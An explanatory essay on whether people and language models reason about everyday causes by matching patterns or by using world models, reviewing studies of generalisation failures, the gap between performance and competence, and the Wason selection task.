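# Do people and language models reason about everyday causes by matching patterns or by using world models?

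## What is the difference between matching patterns and using a world model?

Everyday causal reasoning means judging the likely outcome or cause of ordinary events, such as whether a glass will break when it falls on tile, why the table is wet, or what is in front of someone who has just turned around. People do this easily, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do it too. Researchers disagree about how either does it. One account is that the reasoner works out what follows using a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of the situation. Another is that the reasoner matches patterns, relating the whole input, including its particular content, to patterns learned from experience and giving the answer that fits best.

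Two problems show where the accounts differ. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), two psychologists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told people and language models that Chicago is north of Ali and that Ali turns around, then asked whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. The other problem replaces Chicago with a painting. The answer to both is "north", because turning around doesn't change Ali's location.

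Someone with the right world model needs to keep track of Ali's position, Chicago's position and the direction Ali faces. Turning around changes Ali's direction by 180 degrees but neither position. "North of" depends only on the positions (Chicago is north of Ali if its latitude is higher), so it doesn't change when Ali turns. "In front of" also depends on the direction, so it reverses. The steps are the same if a painting replaces Chicago. This reasoning is content-invariant, so the two problems should be equally easy for anyone who uses it.

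A pattern matcher may treat the city and the painting differently. "Chicago" brings to mind a map, on which north stays the same whatever Ali does. A painting brings to mind a room, perhaps in a museum, where hardly anyone thinks in compass directions and where turning around puts what was in front of you behind you. A reasoner who takes cues from the whole scene could easily answer "south" by mistake. Such reasoning would be content-sensitive, meaning that it changes with the objects even though the structure and the correct answer stay the same. Both people and models did better with cities than with paintings, but this result needs careful interpretation.

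### How a language model answers a two-option question

A language model is a neural network, which is made of a very large number of simple units with adjustable connections. Developers have it predict each next word in text from across the internet, using the words before, and adjust the connections to improve its predictions. Further training on human feedback and sample answers then teaches it to respond to requests. Nobody writes in a rule about compass directions, so anything in the network that bears on Chicago or paintings is there because it helped in training.

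Studdiford and Lupyan gave each model a problem with a blank in it, listed the two possible fillers in random order and asked for the likelier one. At that point a model assigns a raw score, or logit, to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Where the scores were open to inspection, the researchers took the difference:

logit difference = logit(correct answer) − logit(incorrect answer)

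A positive difference means that the model favours the correct answer, and a larger one means a stronger preference. Because models convert logits to probabilities by exponentiating them, a difference of 2 makes the correct answer about seven times as probable as the incorrect one. Researchers can therefore measure how hard each problem is for a model and compare that with the share of people who get it right. The researchers could not see these scores for four commercial models, so they recorded only whether the correct answer appeared at the start of the reply.

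A network might learn to predict the next word in more than one way, so being trained on that task doesn't show that a language model only matches patterns. In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L.A. Paul point out that a model has too few connections to memorise all its training text, so training has to compress it. They speculate that one good way to compress descriptions of the world is to recover something of the world that produced them. They admit that there are many other ways to compress a text, and that believing training had led models to this one took a leap of faith at the time.

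### What a world model would need

Yildirim and Paul describe a world model as a causal abstraction, which leaves out most of the detail of a thing but keeps the structure that determines how it behaves. For example, most people know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball. A person can work this out from a model of how objects move and respond to forces. A reasoner with no such model might still get it right by judging which of the two phrases sounds more plausible. When Yildirim and Paul put the question to GPT-4 in 2023, it answered correctly ten times out of ten, but when they changed "ball" to "sphere" and "box" to "cube", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. Models have improved a lot since then, so the result is only of historical interest, but it illustrates the worry that a model's correct answer may depend on familiar wording rather than a world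 model.

The causal structure of a world model specifies which events change which facts. For example, if Ali turns on the stove, soup on the stove gets warmer, while soup on the table keeps cooling. Someone who knows this should also be able to reason backwards: if they hear that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, they can infer that it was on the table. Studdiford and Lupyan therefore tested reasoning in both directions.

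Many theorists add role-filler independence, the requirement that a relation be represented the same way whatever things stand in it. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), who defend the idea that thought has a language-like format, illustrate this in *The Best Game in Town* with "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". The role of the one who loves is the same in both sentences, and John is the same John in either role. To meet this requirement, Ali has to represent "north of" as the same relation whether cities or paintings fill its roles.

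Studdiford and Lupyan treat role-filler independence as part of having a world model, but a world model can lack the full property. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues note that ordinary maps lack it, because moving a marker on a map also changes part of what the marker represents. Yet maps preserve spatial structure about as well as anything does. So if people treat "north of" differently for different objects, that is clearer evidence against a sentence-like world model than against a map-like one.

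### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) makes the classic argument that thought must have reusable parts. It argues against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with networks of simple units, from which today's language models descend. The argument starts from the premise that anyone who can think one thought can also think its structural variants, which Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity.

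It would be very strange to meet an English speaker who understood "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". A tourist who learns a language from a phrase book, however, might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. People can learn vocabulary piece by piece like this, knowing "cat" but not "deciduous conifer", but grammar doesn't work that way. The usual explanation is that sentences have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and English allows a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase in that order, then anyone who has the grammar for "John loves the girl" also has it for "the girl loves John".

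Fodor and Pylyshyn then applied the same reasoning to thoughts. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts must contain the same parts in a different arrangement. A network might instead represent the first thought by switching on three features: John-as-lover, loving, and girl-as-loved. For the reverse thought it would need John-as-loved, and nothing connects that feature to John-as-lover. Such a network could be capable of one thought but not the other, which never seems to happen in people. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind's architecture is not a connectionist network, though a symbol-using mind might run on one. They were also ready to bet that animals are systematic, so nobody would find an animal that could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but not the one where the triangle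 is larger than the square.

Connectionists have been answering this argument ever since. The argument claims little about accuracy, which matters for the problem about Ali. Systematicity concerns which thoughts a person can have at all. Someone who gets the Chicago problem right and the painting problem wrong has still understood both sentences, so they are not a counterexample. Fodor and Pylyshyn also allow for error by distinguishing competence, the knowledge a person has, from performance, what the person does with it on a given occasion. People often do better at a task with more time or with pencil and paper, and it seems natural to explain that by memory and attention. A difference in accuracy between the Chicago and painting problems gives some reason to doubt a stronger assumption, that people normally reason from the structure the two problems share and disregard the rest.

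### Pattern matching as a theory of thought

People now often dismiss language models as "mere pattern matching", but in the 1980s pattern matching was a serious proposal about human intelligence. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton (1986) asked why people were smarter than machines, even though machines were already faster and more precise. People were far better at picking out objects in a natural scene, understanding language and recalling whatever the context called for. The three proposed to explain these strengths by what they called parallel distributed processing, in which many simple units compute at once.

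A small network built by Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues (1986), in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, makes the idea concrete. It had 40 units, each standing for a feature of a room, such as "oven", "bed" or "small". The researchers asked two people to imagine kitchens, offices and other rooms, 80 in all, and to say which features each room had. From the answers they set the connections: positive between features that tended to occur together, negative between features that tended to exclude each other, and zero where neither told anything about the other. Given a few features as input, the network then changed its units one at a time, moving uphill on a measure of how well the whole pattern hung together:

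goodness = sum over pairs of units (connection × activity × activity) + sum over units (input × activity)

With "ceiling" and "oven" switched on, the network added a coffee cup, a sink and a refrigerator, made the room small, and settled on a typical kitchen. Its forty units allow about a trillion on-off combinations, but when it started from "ceiling" and one other feature, it only ever settled on five, one for each type of room. With "bed" and "sofa" on together, it settled on a different combination, a large bedroom with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace. The network contains no definition of a bedroom, and turning on "sofa" changes how big the bedroom should be. This sensitivity to content is part of how the network works, and it is useful. The network is weak evidence about people, since its builders meant it as an illustration and adjusted the data slightly to bring out their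 points. But it does show how "painting" could fill in a whole indoor scene that nobody mentioned.

Rumelhart and colleagues proposed that people do logic and arithmetic by turning hard problems into a series of easy patterns. Nobody can see the product of 343 × 822 at a glance, but anyone who has been to school can write one number under the other, see that a 6 goes below the 3 and the 2, and then see what to do next. With practice, people can do some of this in their heads by imagining the pencil and paper. In the same chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues list modelling the world, meaning anticipating what an action or event will lead to, among the things people are good at. They propose building these models from the same kind of network that matches patterns, so the founders of this tradition did not think they had to choose between pattern matching and world models.

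Howard Margolis, who taught public policy at the University of Chicago, extended the idea from perception to judgment. According to the psychologist Dominic Massaro's review of *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1987), Margolis held that following a rule reduces to recognising patterns, not the other way round. People "jump" to an interpretation from a partial reading of the cues, which Margolis called "seeing-that" to distinguish it from the slower "reasoning-why". On this view, an odd answer is usually a sensible answer to a different question that is meaningful in the person's own life. For example, someone who says that the painting is now south of Ali may in effect be saying that it is now behind Ali, which is true if Ali was facing it.

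That explanation is attractive, but it may be too flexible to test. Massaro objects that Margolis can find a real-world reading to justify any answer to a well-known logic puzzle, which leaves the hypothesis with no predictive power. The same objection applies to Ali. A content-invariant world model predicts no difference between Chicago and the painting, so a reliable difference counts against it. Pattern matching allows a difference in either direction unless someone specifies beforehand which patterns the words will call up.

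Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, describe pattern matching as an ingredient of intelligence and stress that patterns come at every level of generality. (Lupyan also co-wrote the study involving Chicago and the painting.) In language, "kick the bucket" is fixed word for word, "jog ___ memory" has a slot that takes "her" but not "envelope's", and the frame behind "Lisa bought Mary a book" accepts almost any suitable words. They contrast this with a pocket calculator, which adds 5 + 3 in just the way it adds 3 + 5 because its procedure doesn't depend on which numbers it is given. They argue that people built such machines because human thought is so bad at ignoring content.

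### Behaviour, representation and process

Arguments about Ali and the painting often slide between three claims:

- Behaviour varies with content. People or models give more correct answers about Chicago than about the painting.
- Internal representations carry content. Something in the brain or the network differs according to whether the sentence mentions Chicago or a painting.
- Content-sensitive processes produce the answer. That internal difference is what tips the response towards "north" or "south".

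The claim about representations is almost certainly true. Even a system that used a world model perfectly would have to represent that the sentence was about a painting, if only to report it later. Finding traces of "painting" inside a network is therefore very little evidence about whether it matches patterns or uses a world model.

Behaviour is more informative, but it doesn't reveal the process either. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers keep inferring one from the other, and they give examples of both misleading successes and misleading failures. In one task, an animal sees two identical red shapes and has to choose a pair of identical blue shapes over a mixed pair. Success looks like a grasp of "same" and "different", but later experiments showed that certain animals were responding only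 to how much variety a set contained. Conversely, a young child who knows that hidden objects still exist may fail a test of that knowledge out of boredom. A network can fail similarly if one component represents the structure correctly but a later one distorts it before the network answers. A person who reasons perfectly about compass directions but misreads the sentence about the painting would also produce a content effect.

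To support the claim about process, researchers have to change a component's activity and see whether the answer changes. They can do this in language models but mostly not in people. Studdiford and Lupyan did this in language models, and they argue that although the models encode both abstract structure and particular content, it is the content-sensitive components that make them respond like people.

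Pattern matching and world models are two ends of a range. *How Limited Systematicity Emerges* (O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues, 2014) puts a lookup table at one end, which stores a response for each known situation and has none for a new one. At the other end is a system that processes each feature of the input separately, so it handles new combinations easily but fails on exceptions. People need some of both. They easily understand "fruit flies like a banana" after reading "time flies like an arrow", which takes sensitivity to context. But they can also see the flaw in arguing that a feather is light, that what is light cannot be dark, and that a feather therefore cannot be dark. Seeing it requires holding "light" to one meaning throughout the argument. O'Reilly and colleagues note that even Fodor later counted context-sensitivity among the clearest findings of cognitive psychology.

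They propose that different brain systems sit at different points on the range. The more context-sensitive systems tend to respond first, and the more combinatorial ones, which depend heavily on the prefrontal cortex, take over when there is no good match. If that is right, the painting example misleads people because they find a match, but it is the wrong one. Studdiford and Lupyan similarly allow that a person who puts the painting south of Ali can stop, think again and see the mistake.

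## Do failures to generalise show that language models do not reason?

One common argument that language models only match patterns starts from pairs of problems like the two about Ali. A model solves one problem, a researcher changes a detail that shouldn't matter, and the model gets the new version wrong. Written out, the argument is short:

1. A system that reasons from principles solves structurally identical problems equally well.
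2. Language models do not solve structurally identical problems equally well.
3. So language models do not reason.

Reasoning from principles here means reasoning from the structure of a problem, regardless of its content. The conclusion follows only if there is no other way to reason. The argument also generalises from some problems to all of them, but a model that fails with paintings might still reason from principles about prime numbers. Most of the dispute has been about the premises, though, and the evidence for the second has changed a lot since 2023.

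### Four tests of generalisation

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, the model then used in ChatGPT, could pass tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In one test, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer. Tomer Ullman (2023) made small changes to such stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed it was full of chocolate. It gave the same answer when Sam couldn't read, and even when she had filled the bag with popcorn herself.

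Ullman's stories change the structure of the original, because a transparent bag changes what Sam can see and so what she believes. They test whether a model responds to changes that matter, which a good reasoner has to do as well as ignoring changes that don't. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score, which is sensible if the worry is that the average comes from familiar stories. Later models did much better on the standard tests, but *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the field, still describes models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini as brittle when the stories change slightly.

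In *Embers of Autoregression*, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2023) predicted in advance that a system trained to guess the next word should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. Their approach avoids Massaro's complaint about Margolis, that pattern matching can explain any error after the fact. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The steps are the same for any message, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were likely sequences of words and only 13% of unlikely ones. In 2024 the same researchers tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It did far better, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least likely messages to 92% on the most likely.

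Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple built the GSM-Symbolic test by turning 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Changing the names had little effect on accuracy and changing the numbers had more, but the average drop was modest, from 0.3 points for GPT-4o to 9.2 points for the most affected model. A harder version added an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis. Such remarks lowered accuracy by 17.5 points for o1-preview and by more than 65 points for the weakest performer.

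The remark about small kiwis is better evidence for the second premise than the new numbers are. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinidis (2025) pointed out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder for anyone even when the problem's structure stays the same.

The same issue was at the centre of the argument over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and others at Apple. They gave reasoning models puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A single short procedure solves it for any number of disks, but the number of moves grows quickly:

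moves needed for n disks = 2ⁿ − 1

Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less before answering, though they had room to write more. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers suggested that river crossings of that size were rare in the model's training data.

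Alex Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with the help of a Claude model, that listing every move for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, more than the models were allowed to write. He also pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but models were still marked wrong for not solving them. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but the point about impossible puzzles was correct. When Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* without the impossible puzzles, models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers. Models still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could solve it in stages, so a limit on length didn't explain all their failures.

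In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the Apple results "wrong" and attributed them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The article also reports that Tal Linzen's laboratory at New York University got results similar to Apple's. Every researcher interviewed accepted that failures, especially those of small open models, may not carry over to the newest models.

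### Where robustness stands now

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates sampling stability, whether a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again, from perturbation stability, whether its answer stays the same when irrelevant details change. Only a lack of perturbation stability supports the argument. A model that answers the Chicago problem correctly nine times out of ten, and the painting problem equally often, is unreliable but not content-sensitive.

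The best recent figures come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), for which researchers at Google wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough.

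A drop from about 97% to 86% may not show a failure to generalise. If a system is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it will get four answers out of four right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). Random mistakes could therefore explain most of the drop, even if changing the objects had no effect on the system's answers. To tell whether it did, one would need to know whether a model's mistakes cluster on particular variants.

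The exam is also weak evidence about everyday causal reasoning. Only eight of the 544 questions test reasoning about causes and hypothetical events, and another 16 test common sense and basic physics. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text. Kelly and colleagues also kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores understate how well models do on easy questions in general.

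Results on other tests have moved in the same direction. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 trick questions about space, time and social life. Its makers used to write that ordinary people, who averaged 83.7%, outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%. They have since crossed that sentence out. The human average came from only nine people. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) tested models for contradictions by asking whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models gave plausible arguments for answering "yes" to both. The rate reached 13% in one model then in commercial use, but was only 0.37% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned before answering.

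Models now also prove new theorems. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kelly and colleagues mention computer-checked progress in the same year on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A model can't have copied the solution to an open problem from its training text, which rules out at least the simplest form of pattern matching, recalling a stored answer.

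It is less clear what these proofs show about the rest of a model's reasoning. *The Refutability Gap* (2026) warns that readers get an exaggerated idea of what models can do when companies report successes without the failed attempts, and that outsiders can't search the training data to see how new an idea is. Anyone can still check the proofs. But the second premise is about consistency, and when failures go unreported, a proof is poor evidence of how often the same model would succeed on problems of similar difficulty.

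### What the critics hold

The computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas argued in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) that the model's failures show it does not reason. He tested it on 21 problems. In one, a woman called Mable has a heart rate of 75 beats a minute at 9 a.m. and a blood pressure of 120/80 at 7 p.m., and she dies at 11 p.m. Asked whether she was alive at noon, GPT-4 replied that it couldn't tell. Arkoudas took reasoning to be a matter of justifying conclusions, so he counted bad explanations against the model as well as wrong answers. He acknowledged its flashes of brilliance but judged it "utterly incapable of reasoning". His conclusion about GPT-4 in 2023 doesn't automatically extend to models that write long, checkable proofs.

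In *LLMs are not like you and me*, written soon after GPT-5's release in 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models make mistakes any sensible person could avoid because they never form proper world models. When he asked GPT-5 for the Canadian prime ministers with photographs and dates, it listed Jean Chrétien twice and gave William Lyon Mackenzie King a date of death earlier than his date of birth. Marcus argues that a reasoner who understood that people are born before they die would have noticed the impossible dates. He accepts that models can be useful, but thinks nobody can know in advance when they will fail.

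Mistakes like the one about Mackenzie King's dates suggest that the system didn't check its answer against even a simple model of a human life, but they don't show that it lacked one. Marcus's claim also goes beyond his evidence, because "never" covers every future language model and his examples come from a single generation.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is more cautious. She told Quanta Magazine that training models to write out their reasoning works, but that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and much of it can be removed without harm. She wants models to get the right answer for the right reason so that people can trust them on new problems. In the magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview recorded in July, she said it is creative to combine two unexpected ideas successfully,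 as the unit distance proof did. But she doubted that it makes sense to ask whether a model has transferred its ability to a new area of mathematics when it may have trained on nearly all existing mathematics.

Mitchell doesn't argue from failure alone. Two of her six principles for testing AI are to try new variations of every problem and to distinguish performance from competence. The second limits what the first can show, because a system may fail a variation and still have the competence being tested. Her own example of a bad inference is from success. Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading people's faces, and failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer.

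Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, also interviewed by Quanta Magazine, thinks reasoning models fall between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He calls what they do "approximate retrieval". His laboratory found that replacing a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones didn't make it worse at a formal reasoning task. If so, the written steps aren't the reasoning, but some other process in the model could be.

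### What a failure can hide

The second premise is about performance, but the conclusion is about competence. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, complains that researchers who compare people with machines usually ignore this difference, though psychologists who study infants and animals rely on it. For example, babies watching a puppet show stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. They still drop their favourite toys, because they can't control their hands very well.

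Firestone doesn't use the distinction to excuse every failure. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, which might be because of their vocal tracts. To get around this obstacle, researchers taught sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he failed even when he didn't have to speak, it became more likely that he lacked the competence. Researchers can test language models in the same way, by removing the obstacle proposed to explain a failure and checking whether the model still fails.

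Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024) did this for grammar, among other abilities, in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two ways to test whether a model knows that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". A researcher can ask the model which sentence is better, or compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Models often do better on the second test. Answering a question about grammar involves an auxiliary demand, meaning that it requires something unrelated to knowing the grammar. Hu and Frank found that such demands hurt small models most, so they are a weaker explanation for the failures of the largest ones.

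The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failure always shows a missing competence. In one of their examples, researchers had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

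A dispute over letter puzzles is harder to settle. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat people at problems such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models got worse, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". This stops a model from recognising a familiar answer but, like shuffling the alphabet, it also changes what the task requires, because a person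 or a model has to reject every other option instead of picking the right one.

Millière and Rathkopf discuss two further obstacles. The first is that a model that has to answer at once can do only a fixed amount of computation, though the same model may succeed if it can write out steps first. Studdiford and Lupyan's logit differences, for example, reflect quick answers and not what a model could work out given time. The second is that memorised answers can interfere with a general method. This can happen when a small network learns to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. It can develop a general method for addition while the answers it memorised earlier still interfere. Such a network has a content-invariant procedure but fails on new sums, so it is a direct counterexample to the first premise.

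Something similar may happen in everyday causal reasoning. In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Llama model on short stories in which one event leads to the next. Some stories contradicted common sense. In one, a stressful job costs a woman sleep, the lack of sleep makes her cheerful, and the cheerfulness sharpens her mind. A model should say yes if asked whether the stressful job led to happiness in this story. GPT-4o did well when the story agreed with common sense and badly when it didn't, and asking it to reason step by step didn't fix this. It also did worse when a story told the effects before the causes.

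Yamin and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to write out the chain of causes in the story, and used a simple program to read the answer off the chain. Accuracy on the stories that defied common sense rose to about the level of the ordinary ones. When the researchers gave the model both its chain and the story, the improvement disappeared, at least for the stories told backwards. These results are good evidence that GPT-4o could represent the causes correctly but didn't use that representation when answering a direct question. They are weaker evidence that it could reason with the causes, because the program did the last step.

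In this case, it would have been wrong to conclude from the model's failure that it lacked the competence. Critics can fairly say that a competence that never reaches the answer is of little use to someone relying on the model's advice, but the argument from failure is meant to show what a model can't do.

### Whether people would pass

The first premise applies to people too, so it implies that Studdiford and Lupyan's participants, who did better with cities than with paintings, weren't reasoning from principles either. Someone who thinks that everyday thought is mostly pattern matching could accept this, but then the argument no longer distinguishes people from models. And if those participants were reasoning in some other way, the step from "does not reason from principles" to "does not reason" fails.

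In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosopher Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines by a standard that people don't meet. A good deal of psychology suggests that people think less dispassionately, know their own motives less well and depend more on their surroundings than they commonly assume. Buckner found the same mistake in research on animals. Scientists have compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger behind Plexiglas, and treated the difference in setting as trivial because they assumed that human intelligence didn't depend on such things.

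Buckner's main example in AI is the adversarial image, a picture that a network labels absurdly, such as a pattern of noise labelled an armadillo. When researchers showed people such images with a list of possible labels and asked them to guess the network's choice, people often guessed right. This weakens the case of critics who took the images as proof that networks don't see anything the way people do. Their comparison with a person's considered opinion was unfair, because the network had to pick a label from a list and had no option for a picture that only looked a bit like an armadillo.

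One could repair the first premise by claiming only that a system that can reason from principles will solve structurally identical problems equally well when it has enough time and no distractions. People who go wrong about the painting might pass this test, since they can correct themselves when they think again. But models must then be tested under the same conditions, and many of their well-known failures came from models that had to answer immediately. Millière and Rathkopf add that a model needn't use the human method to pass. A network that adds by a strange but general procedure is competent at addition, while one that looks up memorised sums isn't, even if its answers resemble a person's.

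The critics' best reply is that people and models differ in which mistakes they make and how many. Mitchell (2026) observes in *Jagged Intelligence* that when a person has one skill, others can usually predict that the person will have similar ones, whereas a model can be excellent at one problem and fail at a similar one. An adult who can solve the Tower of Hanoi can normally count coffee mugs without losing track. Song and colleagues likewise separate failures in which models repeat well-known human biases from failures in which they lack a basic ability that people have. A model that puts the painting south of Ali may be making a mistake that people also make, but one that says Sam can't see through a transparent bag probably isn't.

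This reply is good, but it needs evidence that the older tests mostly didn't collect. Ullman and the Apple researchers behind GSM-Symbolic changed the problems and tested models, but left it to readers to judge that people would cope. Yamin and colleagues did test three graduate students, who recovered the correct order of events in more than 98% of a sample of 150 stories. But the students had to reconstruct the chain of causes, which GPT-4o also did well, and nobody asked them the direct questions that GPT-4o got wrong.

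There is a different problem with using *Humanity's First Exam* as evidence for this reply. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a model's failure would look absurd, so the failures they collected were bound to look inhuman. To find out whether people and models fail on the same problems, researchers have to give both the same set, chosen without regard to which problems models fail.

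## How much does content change the way people reason?

The content of a problem changes how people reason about it a lot, though how much depends on the task. Psychologists found this long before language models existed, by giving people problems with the same structure but different content. Many had expected the content to make little difference. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) describes the theory that dominated the field, in which a reasoner forms an abstract representation of a problem and applies general rules to it, whatever the problem is about. The argument from failure relies on much the same assumption about anyone who reasons.

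### The selection task

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known of these problems, the selection task, in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, showing D, K, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter states the rule that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and asks which cards the participant would need to turn over to find out whether it is true.

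Only a card with a D on one side and a number other than 3 on the other can break the rule. The D card needs turning over because its number might not be 3, and the 7 card needs turning over because it might have a D on its back. The K card can't break the rule, whatever its number. The 3 card can't either, because a D on its back would fit the rule, and the rule doesn't cover other letters. The answer is therefore D and 7, but most people choose D and 3, or D alone. Wason and Shapiro (1971) report in *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem* that hardly anyone got it right in four early experiments with 128 students in all.

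Wason and Shapiro first tried to help by giving students practice with the rule. Twelve students turned over 24 cards one at a time and judged whether each made a similar rule true or false. They almost never made a mistake, so they knew what a rule-breaking card looked like. Only two of the 12 then chose the right cards in the selection task. Another 12 had to imagine what could be on the back of each card that would make the rule true or false, and five of them succeeded. In the terms of the last section, most of these students had some relevant competence that didn't show in their performance.

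Wason and Shapiro then gave 16 students the letters and numbers, and another 16 students cards with a destination on one side and a means of transport on the other. The visible sides showed Manchester, Leeds, car and train. The experimenter claimed that every time she went to Manchester she travelled by car. The right cards to choose are Manchester and train, because a train journey to Manchester would disprove her claim. Ten students in the journey group chose correctly, compared with two in the letters and numbers group. Some students in the journey group got versions with the towns and vehicles swapped, so beliefs about how people usually get to Manchester can't explain the result.

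That is a large difference, but the experiment was small, and later attempts to replicate the effect failed, according to *Psychology Classics*, a history of the task from Psychology in Action. Experiments with rules that people enforce in ordinary life had more success. The British post office once charged more for sealed letters, and in one version of the task people checked whether sealed envelopes carried the required fivepenny stamp. *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems* (Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander, 1986), which looked for the same kind of effect in physics, reports that older people who knew the postal system did far better with envelopes than with Wason's cards, while younger people who had never used it did no better.

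In 1982 Cox and Griggs gave 144 psychology students at the University of Florida three versions of a card-selection task, each with a different rule, and varied the order between groups. InThinking's study guide *Cox and Griggs (1982)* reports that only five students (3%) solved the version with letters and numbers. When the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, 87 (60%) solved it. When the rule was that anyone wearing blue must be over 19, which no student can have come across before, 62 (43%) did. Students who started with the letters and numbers were more likely to get the other two versions wrong by picking the cards that the rule mentioned.

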